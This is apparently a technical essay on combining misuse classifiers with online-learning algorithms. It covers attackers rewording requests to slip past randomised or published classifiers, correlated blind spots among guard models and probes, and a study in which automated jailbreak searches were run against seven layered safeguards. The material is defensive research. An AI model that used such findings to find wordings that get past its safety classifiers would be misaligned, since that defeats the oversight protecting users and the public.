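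If the learner reveals which classifier it has drawn before the person chooses a wording, regret grows more slowly than the number of requests. The learner's expected loss is then the weighted average of the losses the experts would have had alone, as in ordinary Hedge. EXP3, which learns only from the expert it follows, is enough to achieve this, with a bound of about 1,080 extra mistakes in 10,000 requests.

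This looks like an argument for publishing the draw, but the two kinds of error behave differently. Suppose eight equally weighted classifiers each allow a different one of eight wordings, and a person can use all eight:

| Request | Draw published | Draw hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Always answered | Refused 7 times in 8 |
| Harmful | Always answered | Answered once in 8 |

Publishing which classifier was drawn helps both attackers and harmless users find wording that it lets through. For any fixed set of probabilities, an attacker who knows which classifier is in use has at least as good a chance as one who has to guess, so publication never reduces misses. Its only benefit in a given round is to harmless users who would otherwise pick the wrong wording. The misses also don't show up in regret. Each of the eight classifiers would let the harmful request through if used alone, so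 a system that always answers it has zero regret.

Ahmadi and colleagues say publishing the draw helps because the learner's interests partly align with those of the people it classifies. In their model, the only malicious party is the opponent who chooses which people arrive. That may fit loan applicants, but not people seeking help with a weapon. A developer that considers a miss as bad as 50 false refusals should keep the draw hidden, even though hiding it protects only a single attempt and an attacker can submit the request again.

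Hiding the classifier can lead to more mistakes, however, if people learn from old decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones, with a classifier's weight multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step back in time. With a deterministic learner and one perfect expert, hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of original wordings that people can turn into the same submitted wording. A harmless user may copy a phrasing that worked last month and get a refusal, and it is harder for the learner to infer what the person originally meant to ask. The result counts wrongful refusals and missed misuse equally,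 so it doesn't show that secrecy lets more misuse through.

### Better bounds since 2023

A learner who sees only reworded requests often can't tell how the other experts would have done. To get around this, Ahmadi and colleagues sometimes use a rule that allows everything. Nobody then has a reason to reword, so the learner sees the original request and can score every expert on it. Their algorithm for adaptive opponents has regret of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring smaller factors.

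Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reduce this to $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same rate as when nobody rewords. They noticed that the learner also sees the original wording when it blocks a request, since the person would have switched if the rule had allowed any alternative. The learner can use these requests too, so it doesn't have to allow everything as often. With their setting, the learner in the running example would allow everything with probability $\sqrt{(\ln 8)/10{,}000}$, or for about 144 requests.

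Those 144 requests are a problem for misuse detection, particularly because the learner has to announce beforehand that it will answer anything. Hutton and colleagues prove that learners restricted to the experts in the pool can't reach the best rate in general, but the penalty is small for small pools. They describe such a learner with a regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\ln N} + N\ln(NT).$$

For eight classifiers the added term is about 90 before constants, so a developer can do without the rounds that allow everything.

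Hutton and colleagues also show that when one expert is perfect, randomisation can reduce the extra mistakes caused by rewording, but only for a limited time. The *Littlestone dimension* $d$ of a pool is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner may have to make if one expert is perfect and nobody rewords. They prove that any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes of order $\min(\sqrt{Td},\, d\Delta)$ over $T$ requests. With $d = 1$ and $\Delta = 1{,}000$, this is about 100 for 10,000 requests and reaches 1,000 at a million requests. Their randomised algorithm comes close to this lower bound on shorter sequences. On longer ones, randomisation does not improve the growth rate.

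Seeing the original wording helps much more. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that the mistake bound is of order $d\ln\Delta$ if the learner sees the original before choosing its rule. If the learner sees only the reworded request, the bound is of order $d\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors. A pool of 10,000 rules has $d$ of at most 13, so with $\Delta = 1{,}000$ rewordings these expressions are at most about 90 and 13,000. A system can sometimes recover the original by linking a request to earlier refused attempts from the same account, but this fails if the attacker opens a new account or does the rewording elsewhere.

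The number of rewordings is also a poor measure of difficulty on its own. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) gives the exact minimum number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee when one expert is perfect. Its measure uses a tree of possible mistakes, as the Littlestone dimension does, but each request has a separate branch for every wording under which the system might wrongly let it through. In the extreme case where people can turn any wording into any other, a request may have infinitely many rewordings, yet the learner makes at most one mistake. Any rule that allows even one wording lets every request through, so an expert can be perfect only if all requests have the same label. The first mistake reveals that label.

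That small bound should not reassure a developer, because it assumes a perfect expert. If people could disguise every harmful request as a harmless one, no classifier that reads only the text could separate them, and the assumption would be false. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how many wordings harmful and harmless requests share.

### Random mixtures of classifiers

Research on image classifiers has also considered whether choosing a classifier at random makes altered inputs less effective. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker who makes small changes to images. They show that no fixed classifier is best against every attack. The attacker alters images near the boundary between two labels so that they cross it. The defender's best reply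 is to relabel the region where they land, but that creates a new boundary for the attacker to exploit.

They also claim that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a mixture classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for a single model trained on altered images.

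Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) dispute such results in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They argue that the usual tests, including the type of attack behind the 55% figure, overstate robustness when the defender draws a classifier at random. Using an attack designed for random mixtures, they found the mixtures more vulnerable than ordinary models trained on altered images. The 55% may therefore be too high.

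There is also a theoretical case for fixed rules, which *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares with mixtures of rules. When there are only two labels, some fixed rule does at least as well as any given mixture, provided the attacker faces no penalty for altering an input.

Let $p$ be the probability that the mixture blocks a given wording, and consider the fixed rule that blocks every wording with $p$ above a threshold $\alpha$. An attacker chooses the wording with the lowest $p$, written $p_{\min}$, and gets past the mixture with probability $1 - p_{\min}$. The fixed rule misses the request if $\alpha$ is at least $p_{\min}$. If the threshold is picked uniformly between 0 and 1, the rule also misses with probability $1 - p_{\min}$. The same calculation works for false refusals, so the average loss of the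 fixed rules over all thresholds equals the mixture's expected loss, and at least one fixed rule does no worse than the mixture.

For example, suppose a system uses a guard model and a probe, and both flag all 100 harmful requests in their original wording. For each request, an attacker can find one wording that fools the guard model and another that fools the probe, but none that fools both. Each classifier also flags a different 1% of the 9,900 harmless requests. If attackers get one attempt per request and a miss counts as 50 false refusals, the expected results are:

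| Rule | Misses | False refusals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one classifier at random | 50 | 99 | 2,599 |
| Block if either flags the request | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| Block only if both flag it | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |

Either classifier alone would miss all 100 requests, and the mixture misses half of them. But the mixture's loss is exactly the average of the losses of the two fixed rules below it, and the veto rule is far better. This argument assumes a known set of requests, however. A learner that chooses the threshold as requests arrive still faces the factor of two that limits every deterministic rule. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a related result for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, and a general method for making them deterministic while keeping their performance.

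Pinot and colleagues' claim and this argument can both be true because their attacker incurs a penalty for altering an input. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 times the value of a successful attack. Rewording succeeds only half the time against the mixture, so the attacker doesn't try. The mixture then has no misses and 99 false refusals, compared with 198 false refusals for the veto rule. Rewording a prompt usually carries very little penalty, so this advantage is likely to matter only where account bans or identity checks make the penalty for a failed attempt large.

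## What correlated errors do to a weighted vote

The veto rule in the last example missed nothing because no wording got past both the guard model and the probe. Real misuse classifiers often fail on the same requests. Regret bounds still hold in that case because they don't assume independent errors, but combining the classifiers can help less, and even the best one may be poor.

### Five classifiers that each miss 10%

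Suppose five classifiers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 0.9% of harmful requests, because at least three of the five must miss the same request. If all five instead miss the same 8% of harmful requests, and each still misses 10% overall, the vote misses about 8%.

| Rule | Misses if errors are independent | Misses if 8 of the 10 points are shared |
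|---|---|---|
| Any one classifier | 10% | 10% |
| Draw one of the five at random | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 8% |
| Block if any one flags the request | 0.001% | 8% |

The random draw does equally well whether or not the classifiers err together. As Hazan points out, its expected loss is a linear function of the weights, so with fixed weights it equals the weighted average of the classifiers' losses. The proof for Hedge also doesn't use the probability that two experts err together.

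Correlated errors remove most of the vote's advantage over the best classifier. On 1,000 harmful requests, the vote misses about 9 if the errors are independent and 80 if they are mostly shared, while the best classifier misses about 100 in both cases. The vote's regret is therefore about −91 in the first case and −20 in the second, and a developer who checked only that regret was low would not notice the difference.

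### The chance that two classifiers fail together

Give each classifier an error indicator that is 1 when it misses a harmful request and 0 when it catches it. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define the error correlation $\rho$ of two models as the correlation between such indicators. The chance that both classifiers miss is the average of the product of their indicators, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

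$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This is also the miss rate of a veto rule over the two classifiers. If each classifier has a miss rate of 10%, the rule's miss rate is 1% at $\rho = 0$ and 6.4% at $\rho = 0.6$. Adding the second classifier therefore cuts misses by 90% if the errors are independent, but by only 36% at $\rho = 0.6$.

When two classifiers have different miss rates, their misses can overlap completely even if the correlation is only moderate. If one misses 10% of misuse cases and the other misses 2%, at most 2% of cases can be missed by both, so $\rho$ can't exceed 0.43. At that value, the weaker classifier catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

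The formula requires the Pearson correlation, measured only on harmful requests. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 in the running example, so a correlation over all traffic would mostly describe false refusals. Li and colleagues report a different coefficient for classification tasks, and it doesn't fit the formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among accurate models and among models from the same developer, but it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. That measure works for multiple-choice questions but not for misuse, because with only two labels, two classifiers that are both wrong always agree.

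### Why more classifiers stop helping

With $N$ classifiers that each err at rate $p$, and an average correlation of $\rho$ between pairs, the share of classifiers that are wrong on a request has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to show that the variance approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ rather than zero as $N$ grows. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the same fact as an effective number of voters, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$. At $\rho = 0.6$, five classifiers count as about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 1.7.

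Sampling the same guard model repeatedly has a similar limit. As the number of runs grows, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of requests that the model classifies correctly more than half the time. Suppose the model flags nine-tenths of harmful requests 95% of the time and the remaining tenth 30% of the time. A single run misses 11.5% of harmful requests on average, and the vote's miss rate approaches 10% as runs are added.

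*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the limit for different models with a common weakness. Each model has a hidden score that mixes a factor common to all the models with noise of its own, and the model errs when its score falls below a threshold. If $r$ is the correlation between hidden scores, the error rate of an infinitely large majority vote is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right),$$

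where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that each err 10% of the time, this gives 3.5% at $r = 0.5$ and 7.6% at $r = 0.8$. The correlation between the errors themselves is lower than $r$, at about 0.25 and 0.51 in these two cases.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how three or more classifiers behave together. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10 of 100 harmful requests, and each pair shares 4 misses, so $\rho$ is 0.33 for every pair.

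| Misses in common | Majority vote misses | Veto rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 requests for every pair | 4 | 4 |
| A different 4 requests for each pair | 12 | 0 |

In the second case, the majority vote does worse than each of its members, while the veto rule catches everything. A developer with labelled requests should therefore test each proposed rule on them instead of predicting its performance from a table of correlations.

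In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this figure overstates how much a better combination could recover. With fifteen models answering a multiple-choice question, one will sometimes be right by luck. When there are only two possible answers, the figure can be meaningless, because one of "always block" and "always allow" is right every time. Giving weak models the same vote as the best one may also explain part of the shortfall. If the correct answers were available as feedback, Hedge could shift its weight to the best model and approach 90.5%.

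### How Hedge discards a useful classifier

Moving towards the best single expert can also be a mistake. Suppose a probe misses 10 of 100 harmful requests and a text filter misses 20, with none in common, and both make the same number of false refusals. A veto rule over the two would catch all 100. With the penalties used earlier, Hedge multiplies a classifier's weight by 0.6 for each miss, so the filter ends with about 0.6% of the probe's weight. After that, the system lets through nearly everything the probe misses, even though the filter would catch it.

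This happens because a miss reduces a classifier's weight by the same factor whether or not another classifier caught the request. The weights reflect how many errors each classifier made, but not which errors overlapped.

An exercise in Hazan's textbook, attributed to Claude Shannon, is to find two stocks that each lose money even though an even mix of them grows. For example, one stock's value could change by a factor of 1.9 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even rounds, while the other does the reverse. Each stock loses 5% every two rounds. An investor who splits the money evenly and rebalances after every round gains 20% per round, because one stock's 90% gain outweighs the other's 50% loss.

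If the system picks between two classifiers at random, its expected number of errors is the average of theirs, even when they err on different requests. It can benefit from that difference only by combining their verdicts on each request.

### Log-odds weights

Liu and Etesami's voting weight, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for an expert with accuracy $p$, goes back to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. Nitzan and Paroush proved that a vote with these weights has the lowest possible error rate if the experts err independently and the two labels are equally likely. Under those conditions, each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of its label by $p/(1-p)$, so adding the logarithms combines the evidence from all the verdicts.

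Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, bound this vote's error rate by

$$e^{-C/2}, \qquad C = \sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac12\right)\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

For five experts with 90% accuracy, the bound on the vote's error rate is 11%, higher than one expert's 10% error rate and far above the vote's actual 0.9%. For twenty such experts, the bound falls to 0.015%. But if 8 of each expert's 10 percentage points of error come from cases that all of them get wrong, the vote of twenty experts is still wrong 8% of the time. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption, because a developer can easily estimate how common each label is and correct for any imbalance.

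For misuse, the correction must also account for how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, and a flag and a pass should carry different weights. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, a miss is as bad as 50 false refusals, and each classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. The score starts at $\ln(1/99) + \ln 50 = -0.7$. Each flag adds $\ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.5$, and each pass adds $\ln(0.10/0.99) = -2.3$. The system blocks the request if the total is positive.

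With two such classifiers, one flag and one pass give a total of 1.5, so the system blocks the request, as it would under a veto rule. With three, one flag and two passes give −0.8, so the system answers. But if the third classifier is a copy of the second, its pass adds no information. The correct total is still 1.5 and the system should block, but the log-odds formula counts the second classifier's pass twice, so the system answers.

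The weights also depend on estimated accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich simulated votes by five experts, with weights calculated directly from each expert's record. These votes needed about 13 labelled cases per expert in one simulation, and about 60 in another, to beat a cruder rule that weights each expert by its accuracy minus one half. A perfect record causes a further problem, because the formula then gives an infinite weight. Their Bayesian version avoids this by using

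$$\ln\frac{1+k}{1+m-k}$$

for an expert that was right in $k$ of $m$ cases, if all accuracies are equally plausible beforehand. An expert that was right 200 times out of 200 gets a weight of 5.3.

### Learned blends

The *exponentiated gradient* algorithm competes with the best weighted blend of the experts and doesn't assume independent errors. Kivinen and Warmuth (1997), in *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors*, introduced it for predicting numbers. To apply it to misuse, let $x_i$ be classifier $i$'s score between 0 and 1, and let the label $y$ be 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless. In each round, the learner predicts the blend $\hat y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, suffers a loss of $(\hat y-y)^2$, multiplies each weight by

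$$e^{-2\eta(\hat y-y)x_i},$$

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. In contrast to Hedge, the size of the update depends on the blend's error, so a classifier gains most when it is right on a request that the blend gets wrong.

Suppose a guard model has 90% of the weight, a text filter has 10%, and $\eta = 0.5$. If the filter scores a harmful request at 0.9 and the guard model scores it at 0.1, the blended score is 0.18, and exponentiated gradient raises the filter's weight to 17.6%. With the scores reversed, the blended score is 0.82. The error is smaller, so the filter's weight falls only from 10% to 8.8%. Hedge would leave the relative weights unchanged after one miss by each classifier, but exponentiated gradient favours the filter because the filter caught the request that the blend would have missed.

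Correlation has an exact effect on this loss. If $N$ classifiers give verdicts of 0 or 1 and each errs at rate $p$, an equal blend has an average squared loss of

$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The weighted vote of the five classifiers at the start of this section has a loss of 0.028 if their misses are independent and 0.084 if most of their misses are shared ($\rho \approx 0.78$). A single classifier has a loss of 0.1.

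Kivinen and Warmuth prove their bounds only for squared loss. Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best blend and $K$ an advance estimate that is at least as large. For scores between 0 and 1, a version of the algorithm that also allows negative weights has a total loss of at most

$$L^* + 2\sqrt{K\ln 2N} + 2\ln 2N.$$

The guarantee becomes much weaker when converted from squared loss into mistakes. Suppose three classifiers each make 200 mistakes, none in common. An equal blend with a threshold of one half makes no mistakes, but its squared loss is about 67, because each of the 600 cases with one wrong verdict out of three contributes $1/9$. The bound allows the learner a loss of about 92. Each wrong decision adds at least $1/4$ to the loss, so the learner could make as many as 368 mistakes. Hedge guarantees about 222 expected mistakes for the same classifiers. The blend would probably do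 far better in practice, but a developer who wants a guarantee on the number of mistakes has no reason to prefer it here.

Ordinary gradient descent is an alternative to exponentiated gradient, and the better choice depends on how many classifiers matter. In an idealised case where the right prediction is the sum of $k$ of the $N$ inputs, the loss bounds are $kN$ for gradient descent and $2k^2\ln 2N$ for exponentiated gradient. With eight classifiers of which two matter, the bounds are 16 for gradient descent and about 22 for exponentiated gradient. With 1,000 rules of which three matter, they are 3,000 and about 137.

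A blend is also a poor substitute for a veto. Each of eight classifiers needs a weight of 1 if any single classifier's flag is to bring the prediction to 1. If all eight then flag the same request, the prediction is 8, and the squared loss for a true label of 1 is 49.

### Combined rules as experts

Hedge can learn to use a veto if the developer enters veto rules as experts, just as it can with committees. Eight classifiers give 255 veto rules, one for each possible committee, including the eight single classifiers. Entering all 255 raises the rounds-only regret bound from about 102 to about 166 in 10,000 requests:

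$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000\,\ln 255}{2}} \approx 166.$$

If the best single classifier makes 200 mistakes, the larger pool has a better guarantee with Freund and Schapire's tuning if the best veto rule makes at most 180.

Whether any veto rule is that good depends on how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Take classifier A from the section on prices, with 10 misses and 190 false refusals, and classifier B, with 20 misses and 180 false refusals. Adding B to A under a veto lowers the total loss by 50 for each of A's misses that B catches, and raises it by at most 180 through extra false refusals. The loss is certain to fall only if B catches at least four of A's ten misses, which requires a $\rho$ of at most 0.33 on harmful requests. If their misses were independent, B would catch eight of the ten on average, and the pair's loss would then be at most 470, compared with 690 for A alone.

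Adding a better rule to the pool doesn't always improve the guarantee. If the best veto rule has a loss of 470, Hedge's bound with all 255 rules is about 1,180, slightly worse than the 1,140 for the eight single classifiers. The veto rule lowers the best loss by 220, but the larger pool adds more than that to the bound. A pool of only the single classifiers and the 28 pairs, 36 rules in total, gives a bound of about 1,010. Developers should start with small combinations and add larger ones only if old labelled requests suggest that they help.

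At the other extreme, a developer could include every possible rule for turning eight verdicts into a decision. There are $2^{256}$ such rules, because eight verdicts can form 256 patterns and a rule can block or answer each one. The regret bound rises to about 942. Running Hedge over this pool takes only 512 weights, one for blocking and one for answering each pattern. Hedge can then learn that two particular flags are reliable together but not alone, but it needs many labels for each pattern.

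Even this pool cannot block the harmful requests that every classifier passes, such as the 8% in the first example, without also blocking the harmless requests that every classifier passes.

### Near-duplicate experts

Adding many combined rules, thresholds or versions of the same guard model as separate experts produces experts that nearly always agree. In an unweighted vote, copies of one classifier can outvote all the others. If five of nine votes come from the same guard model, its output alone decides every request.

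Copies harm Hedge much less, because they lose weight together when they err. Adding four copies of a guard model to the running example raises the pool from 8 experts to 12. If a different classifier is the best, the rounds-only regret bound rises from 102 to about 111. The developer can avoid this increase by dividing one expert's starting weight among the copies and setting the learning rate for eight experts. Hedge then makes the same decisions as it would with a single copy.

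This requires the developer to know which experts are copies. *A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) introduced NormalHedge for large pools where that is difficult. The paper measures regret against the top share $\varepsilon$ of experts instead of the single best one. If a tenth of the pool performs well, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the pool behaves roughly like a pool of ten experts. Freund and Schapire's bound with $\ln(N/n)$ already uses this idea, but the developer has to tune the algorithm for one value of $\varepsilon$, whereas NormalHedge's bound holds for all values at once.

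Let $R_i$ be the algorithm's regret against expert $i$ so far, replaced by 0 if it is negative. In each round, NormalHedge finds the number $c$ for which the average of $e^{R_i^2/(2c)}$ over all experts equals $e$, and then makes each weight proportional to

$$R_i\,e^{R_i^2/(2c)}.$$

Copying every expert the same number of times leaves that average unchanged, so it doesn't affect the decisions. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this with 126 distinct experts over 32,768 rounds. Adding copies raised the regret of a version of Hedge tuned to the total number of experts when several distinct experts were equally good. When only one was good, adding copies lowered its regret, because the higher learning rate helped it settle on that expert faster.

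NormalHedge's advantage is mostly theoretical for a pool built from eight classifiers. Its regret bound approaches $\sqrt{3T(1+\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$ over long sequences, which is about 304 when $T = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 1/8$. Plain Hedge has a smaller bound unless the pool contains more than about 100 million experts.

Chernov and Vovk (2014), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, removed the total number of experts from the bound entirely, which leaves

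$$2\sqrt{T\ln(1/\varepsilon)} + 7\sqrt{T}.$$

In the same example, this is about 988. AdaNormalHedge, from *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015), has a bound similar to NormalHedge's and also accepts unequal starting weights.

NormalHedge gives zero weight to any expert with a higher total loss than the algorithm. A classifier that is weak overall but catches misuse the others miss would therefore have no influence on the vote, unless the developer also entered it as part of a combined rule.

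### Experts with a few common weaknesses

Classifiers can be closely related without being copies. Their losses form a table with one row per classifier and one column per request. If errors depend only on which of three tricks a request uses, say base64, role-play or a rare language, the table has at most three distinct columns besides all-zero ones. Its *rank*, the number of independent patterns needed to build all the columns, is then at most three, however many classifiers there are.

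*Online Learning with Low Rank Experts* (Hazan, Koren and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm whose regret depends on this rank $d$ and not on the number of experts. The algorithm records the patterns it has seen and adjusts how it updates the weights whenever a new one appears, so the developer doesn't need to know $d$ in advance. Over $T$ requests, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T}$. The paper also proves that an opponent can force a regret of at least $\sqrt{dT/8}$, which is about 61 for $d = 3$ and 10,000 requests.

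Hedge's regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, so ignoring constants, the new bound is better only if $d$ is less than $\sqrt{\ln N}$. With three tricks, that requires more than about 8,100 experts. The constant in the proof is 8, so the bound is 800 even for $d = 1$, compared with 102 for Hedge with eight classifiers. Hazan and colleagues present the result mainly as a first step towards algorithms that exploit hidden structure.

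The rank is also sensitive to isolated errors. If each of the eight classifiers misjudges one request that the others get right, the rank is eight, even if they share all their other errors. An approximate rank is less strict because it allows small differences in every entry of the table, but Hazan and colleagues could use it only when losses come from a fixed distribution. *ZigZag* (2017) extends the idea to arbitrary sequences and nearly matches the lower bound, but it does so for a related prediction problem, and the results don't transfer directly to the original one.

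Hazan and colleagues also discuss earlier work on pools that contain only $k$ distinct experts, where the learner doesn't know which experts belong together. If $k$ is small compared with $\ln N$, an opponent can force regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$. A learner that knows the groups can treat each one as a single expert and achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$. Developers usually know which of their classifiers are versions of the same model, so recording the groups and splitting the starting weight within each one is simpler than using an algorithm that has to infer them.

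## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

To predict how often two classifiers will miss the same request, a developer needs their error correlation, preferably measured under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards around a language model. They found that much of it would appear even without the safeguards, and that testing the safeguards separately made the combined system look better than it was.

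### Seven safeguards and three measurements

The system, or *stack*, uses a veto rule and contains:

- a guard model with 8 billion parameters, which judges both prompts and answers
- two linear probes, one on an early layer of the protected model and one on a middle layer
- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the protected model finds improbable
- a token-anomaly filter, which checks the surface of the text without using a model
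- a priming prompt, a standing instruction that encourages the protected model to refuse
- a perturbation aggregator, which runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority, either refusing or answering

The main protected model was Vicuna-7B, and the researchers repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily. Both models date from 2023. For each of 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, they ran an automated attack three times, and the attack adapted to each safeguard.

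"Failing together" can mean several things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three of them:

| Measurement | What the researchers did | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Goal level | Attacked each safeguard separately, with the same goals | Can an attacker reach the same harmful answers past both safeguards, perhaps with different prompts? |
| Prompt level | Gave both safeguards the same prompts | Does a single prompt get past both? |
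| Stack level | Attacked all the safeguards working together | How often does the whole system fail? |

The previous section's formula for joint misses applies only at the prompt level. If an attacker can get every goal past a guard model with one set of prompts and past a probe with another, the two safeguards fail on exactly the same goals. But a veto rule over them could still block all of those prompts.

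### How much correlation appears without safeguards

The attack succeeded on 74% of attempts against the unprotected Vicuna. It involves chance, so it doesn't succeed on exactly the same goals each time. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three runs against the unprotected model. The correlations between pairs of runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. A correlation between two safeguards is evidence of a shared weakness only if it exceeds that level.

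No pair of safeguards had a goal-level correlation clearly above 0.62. Among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, which is small given that the control's three values differed by up to 0.094 and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less. The guard model blocked nearly everything, so it had few failures to compare with those of the other safeguards.

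This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently. Five of the seven left attack success between 72% and 75%, about the same as with no protection. Attacking a safeguard that has no effect is much like attacking the unprotected model again, so we would expect a correlation near 0.62. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether effective safeguards miss the same attacks.

Differences in difficulty between goals can also produce correlation. Suppose half of the goals are easy, and an attack on either of two safeguards succeeds on them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and attacks succeed 10% of the time. For any given goal, the two safeguards fail independently. Each fails on half of all attempts, and both fail on

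$$\tfrac12(0.9^2) + \tfrac12(0.1^2) = 41\%,$$

which gives a correlation of 0.64 although the safeguards have no weakness in common.

Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for each goal's difficulty, measured by its success rate on the unprotected model. The average correlation among the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explained 71% of the correlation. That share was 34% on Llama-2, and 48% on Vicuna with a different attack.

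The control is also hard to estimate when attacks rarely succeed. On Llama-2, where about 15% of attempts worked, the first two runs gave a control correlation of 0.50. No pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run added control correlations of 0.24 and 0.17, and the results no longer supported that conclusion.

### What each safeguard changed

For the prompt-level test, the researchers collected 800 attack prompts, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected Vicuna model. They then ran all 800 through every safeguard and the unprotected model.

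| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Attack success | Correlation with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |

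The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a correlation of exactly 1 because both let through all 800 prompts, so their shared failures are the unprotected model's failures. Without the last row, a developer might wrongly conclude that they have identical blind spots. The priming prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers rather than blocking prompts, so their effect shows only in the other two columns.

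A high block count can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.965, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded, and its correlation was 0.52. A developer should therefore count the blocked prompts that would otherwise have obtained a harmful answer.

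### The assembled stack

A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict the stack's failures by counting the goals on which every safeguard failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared that prediction with the results of direct attacks on the assembled system.

| Safeguards on Vicuna | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
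| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

For the six safeguards without the guard model, multiplying the separate attack success rates, which assumes independent failures, gives a combined attack success rate of about 14%. Counting shared failures raises the prediction to 47%, and the actual rate was 57%. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

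Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards. Chance in the attack could explain much of it. The prediction counts a goal as breached only if the separate attacks on every safeguard all succeeded, so one unlucky search looks like protection. By the joint-failure formula, two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about

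$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 67\%$$

of goals, 7 points below the 74% for a single run. The measured gaps for the four pairs were 7 to 9 points. The prediction would thus be too optimistic even for safeguards that did nothing and never interacted, which is a further reason to attack the assembled system directly.

On Llama-2, the six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The strongest safeguard alone let through 5.3%. The full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but if the attempts were independent, this result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%.

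### False refusals in a stack

The benchmark pairs its 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of the harmless requests. Adding a single safeguard left refusals at 8 with either text filter, but raised them to 26 with the guard model and 39 with the priming prompt. Sixty of the 100 harmless requests were refused under at least one safeguard, fewer than the 81 expected if the refusals had been independent.

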